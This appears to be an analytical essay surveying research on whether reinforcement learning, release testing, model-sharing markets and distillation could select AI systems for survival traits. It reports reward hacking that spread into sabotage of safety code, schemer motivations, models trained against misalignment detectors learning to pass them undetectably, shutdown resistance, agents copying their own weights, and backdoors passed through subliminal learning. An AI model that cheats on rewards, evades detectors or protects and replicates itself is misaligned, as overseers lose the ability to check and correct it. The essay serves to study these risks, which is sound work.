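where r is its reward, and r̄ and σᵣ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model then learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts, about 97% of groups of eight are like this.

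The behaviour must also occur where it earns a reward. If it helps with only one task in 10,000, ten million rollouts include 1,000 in which it could help, and a one-in-a-million behaviour will probably occur in none of them.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If RL can reinforce only what a model already does, it could make existing traits more common but not add new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods have this limit. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after RL.

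The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. An original model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. In another experiment, training raised the success rate at the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain these results. Yue and colleagues checked the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that an original model had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

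Later studies support this in part. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model failed before RL and solved afterwards. The original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning and a much larger gain from better formatting.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a trained model's behaviour the original model would need to match its performance. RL had raised a four-billion-weight model's first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The original model reached 18.4% when its top choice of word was replaced with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was about 4% of the time. Making it begin with "Alright", with no other changes, recovered about a third of the gain. However,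 each replacement also affected the text after it, because the original model continued from that word, and its answers nearly doubled in length.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from the training problems every Countdown puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or any longer version of that pattern. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the pattern anyway. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget.

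*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the RL-trained version of a model kept its lead over the version without RL, even at 512 attempts, when the model had the component skills before RL. The version without RL caught up within 32 attempts when the model lacked those skills, which suggests that RL had only amplified existing behaviour.

Other results differ on how much preparation a model needs. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a model with four billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. But amplification alone can raise average accuracy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL could take a model from two-part problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had seen some combined problems in earlier training. Without that exposure, RL brought no improvement,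 even though the model had the separate skills.

Examples from a stronger model can supply variation that a model's own attempts lack. Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve, then applied RL, and repeated this for three rounds. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL.

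Part of the disagreement comes from treating failure in a few hundred attempts as inability. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about one in 4,000 tests of 256 attempts, but it could appear in a training run with millions of rollouts. Complex solutions also need not consist of independent, very rare steps. A solution that requires five skills, each of which works 10% of the time, appears about 100 times in ten million rollouts. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 90%, the solution works 59% of the time.

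*Primitives and Paths* (2026), the most recent overview, similarly concludes that a model may be able to learn a task even if it never produces a complete solution before training, because it may already have the separate parts. The evidence supports the view that RL can combine common, rewarded parts in new ways, but there is much less evidence that it can build an ability whose parts the model lacks.

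### Reward hacking

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, with rewards based on reply length. When there was little or no penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour, models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols that were the right length. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without doing this.

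They suggest that RL has more chances to find a hack by chance because it samples at every word. ES rewards changes that work across a whole neighbourhood of slightly different networks, so a hack that works in only one of them earns little reward. This is plausible, but they tested only one simple reward, with four runs for each setting.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used RL to train it in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for AI safety research. When the instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer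 led to the wider misbehaviour.

The experiment shows that rewarding one behaviour can bring others with it. Similarly, when one gene influences several traits, selection for one trait can change the others. Training can therefore produce an unwanted trait without rewarding it, if it links that trait to something that is rewarded. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often models would discover such hacks unaided.

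### Being rewarded and being selected to survive

During training, a high score preserves the pattern of computation that produced it, not the model as a whole. The program changes the model's weights whether the score is high or low, and developers decide later which finished models to keep.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris use this idea to predict what AI systems will want. On their account, an AI should come to have motivations that cause behaviour that in turn causes training to select those motivations. They describe three broad kinds of AI that could do well:

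- A *fitness-seeker* wants high reward, or some other sign that training will reinforce its behaviour.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run and seeks selection as a means to it.
- An AI with a *kludge* of motivations has a mixture of drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together.

If all three behave the same way in training, they score equally well, and the outcome depends on which motivations training tends to produce, just as mutation rates matter more when two variants are equally fit. If kludges started out a thousand times as common as schemers and both scored equally well, selection would leave that ratio unchanged. Mallen and Shlegeris call such starting tendencies priors and consider them important but hard to predict.

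*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motive behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important possibility, that an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks how the model would apply to systems that keep learning after release, for which selection would continue beyond training.

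### Which survival traits could training supply?

Capturing resources within a task is the easiest to explain. An agent that writes software may do better if it obtains more computing time, information or access. Each of these steps can be common and can raise the score by itself, so RL has many opportunities to reinforce them. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses, suggests that training could instil a desire for things that were merely useful for earning reward, such as knowledge, power or resources. A habit of acquiring them might not extend beyond the tasks that rewarded it, but the Anthropic experiment shows that such generalisation is possible.

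RL can directly reward resistance to shutdown only if some training tasks involve an interruption that would lower the score. Suppose one task in 10,000 does, and a model avoids the interruption in one of every 1,000 attempts at such a task. Ten million rollouts would then contain about one example of this behaviour. Developers could also penalise it, so that training selects against it. But pretraining is another source of the trait, because human writing is full of people and fictional machines that protect themselves, and a model can imitate them without having been selected for survival.

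A model must complete several steps to copy itself to another computer, and ordinary training rarely rewards the whole sequence. But most of the steps, such as moving files, renting servers and starting programs, are routine in software work, so training can reward each of them for its ordinary uses. A model may therefore learn all the steps without crossing a fitness valley. The experiments on combining skills suggest that it might then combine them if a task or motive called for it.

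An AI's lasting drive to protect its goals from further training is the hardest trait to predict. An AI with this drive would have to understand its situation and accept short-term losses for a later benefit. RL would not favour the drive if AIs with it scored no better than AIs without it. The drive could still arise through imitation, generalisation from some rewarded behaviour, or chance, and good scores would then keep training from removing it.

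## Testing, release and markets as filters on AI models

After training, the developer tests the model and releases or scraps it, customers choose among the released models, and other developers build on those whose weights are public. These decisions act on whole models, so they resemble natural selection, or at least breeding, more closely than gradient descent does. They also involve far fewer variants.

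### Choosing what to release

Developers rarely say how many finished candidates they reject. Suppose a company trains 16 candidates for each release, keeps the best, and makes four releases a year, each built on the one before. Each choice provides 4 bits of selection, or 16 bits a year. If all 16 bits acted on one trait, they could take it from one candidate in 65,000 to every model. But the company trains only 64 candidates a year, so a trait that rare has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing among them, compared with 47% for a trait that occurs in one candidate in 100.

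Even a prolific developer produces few variants by biological standards. Alibaba has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family, according to Fortune (2026). If there were 16 candidates for each release, that would be about 7,400 finished models, whereas one of Lenski's flasks produces 495 million new cells a day.

A filter cannot create a trait, and there is a simple limit on how far it can spread one. If a fraction x of candidates have the trait and a fraction f of all candidates pass, the trait's share among those that pass is at most

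x/f,

and it is that high only if every candidate with the trait passes. Imagine 100 candidates, of which 80 behave well, 19 misbehave visibly and one misbehaves only when nobody is checking. Rejecting the 19 leaves 81, so the covert share rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Repeating the same test changes nothing, because all 81 pass again.

The risk could build up over many releases if the developer made each model from the last and covert misbehaviour always carried over. Each release would then have a 1.2% chance of acquiring it, and it would more likely than not be present after 56 releases, compared with 69 if there were no test. Most of the risk therefore comes from the one candidate in every hundred that misbehaves covertly, and the test adds little.

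A trait that improves test scores can spread faster. Keeping the best of 16 candidates could make a trait up to 16 times as common. But if the trait occurs in 1% of candidates and raises the score by one standard deviation, about 4% of the winners have it.

### Screening a model or training it to pass

Developers can use a test for misbehaviour to screen finished models, or they can make passing it a training goal. MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argued that screening is much safer.

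In his example, 90% of a developer's training methods produce *misaligned* models, meaning models whose aims differ from those the developer intended. 90% of aligned models pass a test, as do 10% of misaligned ones. The developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one by another method. Of all the models trained, 9% are aligned and pass and 9% are misaligned and pass, so a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned, up from 10% before the test.

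If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the figure probably stays near 10%. MacDermott assumes that a small change in weights would let any failing misaligned model pass. Gradient descent can find that change, so a model that would have been detectably misaligned becomes undetectably misaligned. He compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence will mostly find people who know French, but advertising a million pounds for the translation will attract people who use a chatbot.

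Screening exerts little selection pressure because it only discards models. In the example, getting a pass takes five or six training runs, or about 2.5 bits of selection. Training against the test adds directed variation, which can produce a way of evading the test that no candidate had before.

MacDermott accepts that screening may still achieve little. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass a test as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. Five such tests would raise the share to about 24%, but only if a misaligned model that passed one test was no more likely to pass the others.

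The calculation also assumes that training runs are independent. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that successive runs are often nearly identical and that the same people tend to devise all the methods, so each failure is evidence that the next run will fail too. For example, if there is an even chance that 20% of the developer's runs produce aligned models and an even chance that none do, a model that passes on the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned, but one that passes after ten failures is only 19% likely to be.

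Repeated screening can also turn into training. If a developer patches a rejected model and retests it until it passes, the result depends on whether patches more often cure the misbehaviour or hide it. If they hide it ten times as often, ten in eleven of the models that eventually pass still have it. A milder version occurs when developers start afresh but use earlier scores to decide what to try next. MacDermott acknowledges that companies normally use such tests this way and that models can become fitted to the test, though he thinks the effect is far weaker than in training. He is probably right for a handful of attempts, but the difference could largely disappear over thousands of automated ones.

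The reply also argues that training against a test is sometimes the better choice. Bayes' rule gives

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned one passes).

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned go from 1:9 to even. Training against the test might make every misaligned model pass, so the test would no longer distinguish them from aligned ones. Such training would still be the better policy if it raised the share of aligned models above 50%. The reply suggests that this could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good behaviour and its values are still forming.

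*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence on the dispute. The researchers trained models against *probes*, small classifiers that detect harmfulness or dishonesty from a network's internal activity. When the probes stayed fixed, a model could learn to satisfy them completely while still complying with harmful requests, as MacDermott would expect. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, harmfulness and dishonesty fell, and simple probes could still detect what remained. However, the models often gave empty or disrupted answers to harmful requests instead of refusing them. The experiment still counts against the view that training on a detector must fail.

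### Three million models, few lineages

Many more models exist outside the developers' own filters. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, lists about 3.2 million on its *Models* page. Many are altered copies. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined the 2.6 million models on the site in February 2026 and used developers' records to trace which models were derived from others. They found about 244,000 fine-tuned models and 270,000 adapters, which are small trainable additions to an unchanged model. Another 125,000 were *quantized* copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, and about 14,000 were mergers of several models.

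Most lines of descent among models end quickly, though a few are long. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models and found some family trees nearly 40 generations deep. The data contained 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains that continued to a grandchild, and 10,965 that reached a great-grandchild. On average, a fine-tuned model had only 0.21 fine-tuned children. A biological lineage with so few offspring would soon die out. For the number of models carrying it to hold steady, a trait that first appeared in a fine-tuned model would need to make developers build on that model almost five times as often.

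Some recent models had not yet had time to produce descendants, and developers do not record every parent. Still, the newer data have a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues found that only 29,286 models, about 1% of the total, had both a recorded parent and recorded descendants. Developers also tended to keep building on the parents of those models rather than on the models themselves.

Laufer and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of effective population size. They found about 120 million pairs of fine-tuned models with the same parent, out of 18.3 billion possible pairs, so the probability that two randomly chosen fine-tuned models share a parent is about one in 152. In an idealised population of size Ne, that probability is 1/Ne, which gives an effective population size of about 152. The estimate pools several years of releases and leaves out adapters and mergers, but it suggests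 that chance could easily outweigh an advantage of less than about 0.7%, even on a site with millions of models.

Such a population can still inherit traits well. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that large models usually keep most of their internal representations after fine-tuning. Their resemblance to the base model fades with each further round but remains detectable after several. A trait in a popular base model could therefore reach thousands of descendants.

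Nobody has measured this for survival traits across the whole site. Laufer and colleagues tracked entries in the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and task. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of cases and tasks in 23%. Models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, because developers tended to make the same changes, such as dropping languages other than English. With random mutation, they would have resembled the parent more than each other.

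A model's recorded parents are only part of its ancestry. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced Olmo 3 Instruct to 409 upstream sources through chains of up to eight links. Some of these chains ran through training data that other models had helped produce.

### Why popularity is not variety

Download counts are much larger than model counts, but they do not measure mutation supply, because every exact download of a given model has the same weights. Fortune reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months. Divided among 460 models, that is an average of about 6.5 million each. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, notes that the counts record file retrievals, not use. Downloads can still matter to selection, because a widely downloaded model has more chances to become a parent.

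Running a model many times doesn't create new variants. A million running copies of one model receive different prompts and produce different outputs, so a behaviour with a one in a million chance may well occur somewhere. But the difference disappears when the session ends, and later copies cannot inherit it unless a memory file, a saved prompt or later training preserves it.

The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin’s LLMs* that natural selection is already shaping AI and that, in a population this large, even a one-in-a-million mutation is dangerous because a single escape would be enough. The size of the population supports this argument less than it seems to. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's figures, the number of models on the site grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 2,500 a day, so even if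 each one were a new variant, a one-in-a-million trait would arise about once every 400 days. Constellation Research quotes a rate of about 200 new derivatives a day for Qwen, the largest family, which implies a wait of around 14 years.

The model in which the trait arose would probably go unnoticed, since 85.6% of models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads. Even if it were noticed, its line could still die out. By Haldane's equation, a single copy with a 10% reproductive advantage has about an 18% chance of founding a lasting lineage. The argument is much stronger for common traits, because if one new model in 1,000 had a trait that helped it spread, two or three such models would appear every day.

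### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* tests how quickly competition can change a small population of AI systems. Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues set up groups of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

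Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but the agent paid one unit for every *token*, or fragment of text, that it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was told anything about the payment rules or the results, so selection was blind in that respect.

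In a neutral control without payments, the researchers removed two randomly chosen agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. They ran each condition ten times.

| Average per run | Errors cost money | Tokens cost money | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
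| Agents replaced | 19 | 50 | 50 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The prompts came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations" where errors cost money, and lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens cost money.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tended to add detail when it rewrote prompts, whether or not selection favoured it. Such a bias could explain part of the improvement in the market that penalised errors, but probably not most of it, because that market replaced fewer than half as many agents as the control and still ended with significantly higher accuracy. Its rise in token use was not significantly greater than the control's. In the market that charged for tokens, selection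 had to overcome any such bias.

### Why one or two turnovers were enough

In a population of 20 agents, 19 replacements turn the population over about once, and 50 turn it over two and a half times. By comparison, a mutation with a 5% advantage took hundreds of generations to spread through Lenski's bacteria.

Selection in the markets was far stronger. An agent that paid for its errors had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it lost an average of 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. An agent that paid for tokens lost money at a similar rate unless it used fewer than 100 per answer. Even in the last round, the average answer in that market cost 60 units more than it earned, so selection still favored shorter answers.

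Useful variants were also common. The model could already do long multiplication if it wrote out the steps, so adding a phrase such as "Work through each problem step by step" to the prompt was enough to make it more accurate. A language model asked to improvise on a prompt about arithmetic is quite likely to write such a phrase, and the first 20 prompts already included some variation. The whole experiment produced only 1,751 prompts, so if the useful change had occurred in one rewrite in a million, it would have had about a 1 in 570 chance of appearing at all.

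The researchers had also made rapid change more likely by using a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They chose five-digit numbers so that accuracy could rise or fall. The results show that a small population can adapt quickly when the change is easy and strongly rewarded, but not how often real markets meet those conditions.

### Correlated traits

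Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody there paid for wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, which tend to change together because they have a common cause. Here the cause is writing out the steps, which takes more tokens and makes errors less likely. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between the two traits was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the control as in the markets. Selection for short answers therefore favoured prompts that kept agents from writing out the steps.

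When selection shifts one trait, a correlated trait shifts by roughly

Δy ≈ b Δx,

where Δx is the change in the first trait and b is the average difference in the second trait that accompanies each unit of difference in the first, counting only inherited differences. In the token market, average use fell by 149 tokens and accuracy by 27 percentage points, or about 18 points per 100 tokens.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome to what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, because the agents survived by giving cheap answers of little use. The comparison is fair under his definition, which doesn't require intent. Quality could fall in a similar way in real markets where companies pay for tokens and nobody checks the answers. Customers who do check would probably reject an agent that is wrong nine times out of ten.

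The experiment did not test self-protection or resource seeking. The agents could only submit answers, so a prompt could help them avoid removal only through those answers. The token market favoured agents that used fewer resources. Self-protection and resource seeking could still spread without being rewarded directly if they were correlated with traits that are rewarded. For instance, customers might prefer agents that keep working through obstacles, and those agents might also be more likely to work around an attempt to stop them.

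A version of the same experiment could address it by giving agents an action that delays their removal. The neutral control would measure how often rewriting produces prompts that lead agents to take that action. If one rewrite in 100 did, a run with 50 replacements would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such prompt. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 0.5%, and selection would usually have no such prompt to favor, however much the action helped.

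## Copying from model to model

Selection can spread a survival trait only if later systems inherit it. AI systems pass on traits through their weights, through outputs that other models train on (*distillation*), and through text such as prompts, memory files and agent skills (stored instructions that an agent can reuse). The table gives rough times for the copying itself, excluding the wait until someone makes the next copy.

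| Channel | What the copy inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | Everything in the weights | Nowhere | A file transfer | Minutes |
| Fine-tuned or merged weights | Most of what the parent learned | New training data, or a second parent | A short training run, or arithmetic on two files | Minutes to days |
| Distillation | Whatever the parent's outputs convey | The choice of outputs, and chance in sampling them | Thousands of short texts to billions of tokens | Hours to days |
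| Prompts, memories and skills | The text, but not the weights | Paraphrasing, editing and mixing with other text | One message or file | Seconds to minutes |

Exact copying enlarges a population without adding variation. A model with eight billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection transfers in about two minutes. If every copy could make another at that pace, one model would become a million in about 43 minutes, but the mutation supply would still be zero. Researchers have reported that AI agents copied their own weights in tests, but as Arend Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a lineage of perfect copies cannot evolve. Extra copies do make a lineage harder to wipe out by accident.

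Fine-tuning a copy of a model introduces variation while preserving most of the parent's traits. Merging combines the weights of several models, so one model can inherit improvements from separate lineages, as in recombination. Most of this variation is directed, because a developer normally chooses the data or the parents. Some research projects automate the process by merging and mutating the weights of a population of models. Hintze suggests that a model could also copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of text that each generation inherits and alters. He did not test this and knows of nobody who has.

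### Why random errors break programs

Copying errors in software could in principle supply blind variation, but nearly all of them do damage. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports that the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates only a fraction of a percent of random changes. Languages designed for digital evolution, such as Avida's, tolerate between several percent and several tens of percent. The paper gives 10% to 40% as the ideal share of neutral mutations, because a population can then accumulate harmless changes until a useful combination appears.

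Suppose a program must go through three random changes without breaking. If 0.5% of changes are harmless, one series in eight million succeeds. If 20% are harmless, one in 125 does.

Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no computer virus that had evolved new functions by itself, although viruses had been spreading for almost three decades by then. Many viruses changed their appearance from copy to copy, but their behaviour stayed the same, so selection had nothing new to build on. The researchers argue that evolving software could get around the brittleness of code by copying whole working functions from other programs, much as bacteria acquire genes from other bacteria.

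A language model that rewrites code can do better still, because it can change many lines at once and keep them consistent. Hintze asked models to write a program that trains a small network to reproduce that same program. Five leading commercial models and two open-weight ones, with 27 and 31 billion weights, succeeded within five rounds of feedback, but none of the smaller models he ran on his own hardware did.

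Rewriting by a capable model largely removes the problem of broken code, but useful variants are still needed. The number of working rewrites with a survival trait is the total number of rewrites, multiplied by the share that still work, multiplied by the share of those that have the trait. Raising the share that work from 0.5% to 50% increases this number a hundredfold, but that may still be too few if rewriting almost never produces the trait.

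### Language models that copy themselves

Hintze's main experiments used tiny networks of about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. He trained each network to output a single text, its *genome*. The genome was also a program that built a new network and trained it to output the genome. The networks generated each character partly at random, so their output sometimes contained errors, which were the mutations. The networks ran in a sealed environment that supplied the computing and applied the same rules to all networks.

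The simplest version copied itself well but could not evolve. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 all had fatal errors. Hintze then added text that the program ignored, and a harmless misspelling appeared there. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the misspelling, and when one of them produced 20 offspring, they all inherited it too.

He built a deliberately poor replicator of this kind to see whether selection could improve it. It made exact copies only 5.5% of the time, and its settings were spread over 48 lines that errors could disable without breaking the program. A population of 100 competed under a fixed limit on computation. Each network used some computation for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, and 100 offspring drawn at random formed the next generation. This was blind selection because no outside score determined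 which networks reproduced.

At first the population nearly died out. An average ancestor left 24 offspring, of which only about 1.3 were exact copies, and in the next three generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 networks could reproduce. But after 16 generations, copies were exact 92% of the time. Two mutations caused the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of settings. One mutation made the network wider, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 networks that could reproduce in the last generation had inherited both.

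Sixteen generations were enough because useful mutations were common and had large benefits. Nineteen out of 20 copies contained an error, and many errors could shift the settings. The first mutation raised the share of exact copies from 2 in 24 to 12 in 21.

Selecting on the wrong quantity had the opposite effect. In an earlier run, Hintze gave models that had trained less a proportionally higher chance of becoming parents, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and the population went extinct one generation later.

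### The same task with two kinds of genome

Another lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple simulated agent. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and could tell them apart only by remembering what it had seen. Hintze arranged the training so that mutations fell mostly in the table, where about four letters changed per copy. At each step a program scored 20 offspring and continued from the best one that could still reproduce.

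The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. There are about 10⁶⁹ possible tables, but the lineage found a perfect one after sampling about 2,100 offspring because selection kept partial progress. The search went about as fast when a simple program, rather than the language model, mutated the table, so the model was no better than ordinary mutation as a source of variation.

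Anything that selection did not act on tended to decay. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated, and the network answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Survival traits that brought no advantage and safeguards that nobody checked would presumably decay in the same way.

In the last of these experiments, networks inherited weights directly instead of training from scratch. Each network produced a program that copied the network's weights, changed a few at random and contained a table for the same block-catching task. Hintze ran 400 populations of 100 networks, at four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Average accuracy rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled.

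At the highest mutation rate, where about one weight changed per copy, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown. Twelve others survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a two-character change had disabled the instruction that altered the weights, and this version took over because none of its offspring carried a fatal error. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations died out.

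A population in this experiment could make up to 500,000 copies, more than 200 times as many as the lineage that solved the task. It did worse because about 70% of the program was code for copying, so a random change to the weights was far more likely to damage reproduction than to improve the table. Raising the mutation rate could not help, since it increased both kinds of change.

Hintze acknowledges that he designed the first replicators with the help of a language model, and that the machines that evolved were narrow and performed simple tasks. The experiments show that language models can undergo Darwinian evolution, but they don't show that large models would do so under ordinary conditions.

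### The cost of teaching a child

A large model's knowledge does not fit in a short genome, so its offspring would have to learn it from the parent's outputs. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with 600 million weights. It was too small to write a self-copying program, so he first fine-tuned it to recite one. A new network with random weights then trained on up to two billion tokens of the parent's text, guided by the parent's probabilities for each next token.

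Producing this child took about two days on a professional graphics processor, at a rental cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer card. The child recited the program almost perfectly. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, it had about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. If every generation kept a third of its parent's advantage, great-grandchildren would have less than 4% of the original advantage.

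Training on more text would help, but slowly. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's advantage, although a straight line fitted the results equally well. He estimates that training 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take one consumer graphics card four and a half years. He concludes that evolving a population of good copies is infeasible for now, but says cheaper hardware or better algorithms could change this. He studied only one real model and measured the survival of knowledge over only one generation.

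The child was more likely to keep the facts its parent was most confident about, and it resembled its parent least on kinds of text that the parent rarely generated. Other researchers have found that when models train on model output for many generations, rare content disappears and quality can eventually collapse, unless developers keep adding real data.

This loss resembles drift through a transmission bottleneck. If content appears in one of every million outputs, a sample of 10,000 outputs has a 1% chance of including it. A sample of two million includes it twice on average but misses it 14% of the time. Once it is missing from the training data, the child model is unlikely to pass it on. A survival behaviour that a model shows once in a million outputs would usually be lost in the same way.

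### Inheritance through unrelated data

A trait can also pass to a new model through seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a number, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often, although it had never seen the instruction and the lists contained no text about cats.

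In Cloud's experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly from the start. The group's mathematical explanation is that if two models begin with the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that later work transmitted capabilities and *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) in this way.

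Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, detected some transfer between different models, but usually much less than between identical ones. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

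Another form of distillation weakened the condition much further. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left these names out in a related test, transfer fell sharply.

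The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in students that trained a small adapter but not in students that trained all their weights. It also depended on context. With one adapter size, students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights, so adapters are not essential, but Nief and colleagues' results are still evidence that the transfer is fragile.

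*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. The researchers trained three teachers to prefer owls, then used each model's number lists to train the next, always starting from a fresh copy of the same base model. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the base model never did in 300 answers. After the first students, each generation mentioned owls about 90% as often as the one before.

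Those figures are probably higher than a typical teacher would produce, because the researchers chose two of the three lineages for the large share of the teacher's outputs that passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers trained in the same way. In a fourth lineage, where few outputs passed, the trait died out.

A model could also carry the trait without showing it in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, so a developer who tested only its answers in that setting would have missed the trait. But its internal activity still differed from the base model's in the direction associated with the preference, and adding a tenth-generation model's internal shift to the base model made the base model mention owls.

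Rare facts are lost in distillation while an irrelevant preference is passed on, probably because the preference slightly changes many outputs. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared equally often. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A general disposition towards self-protection could therefore be easier to inherit than a rare trick for avoiding deletion.

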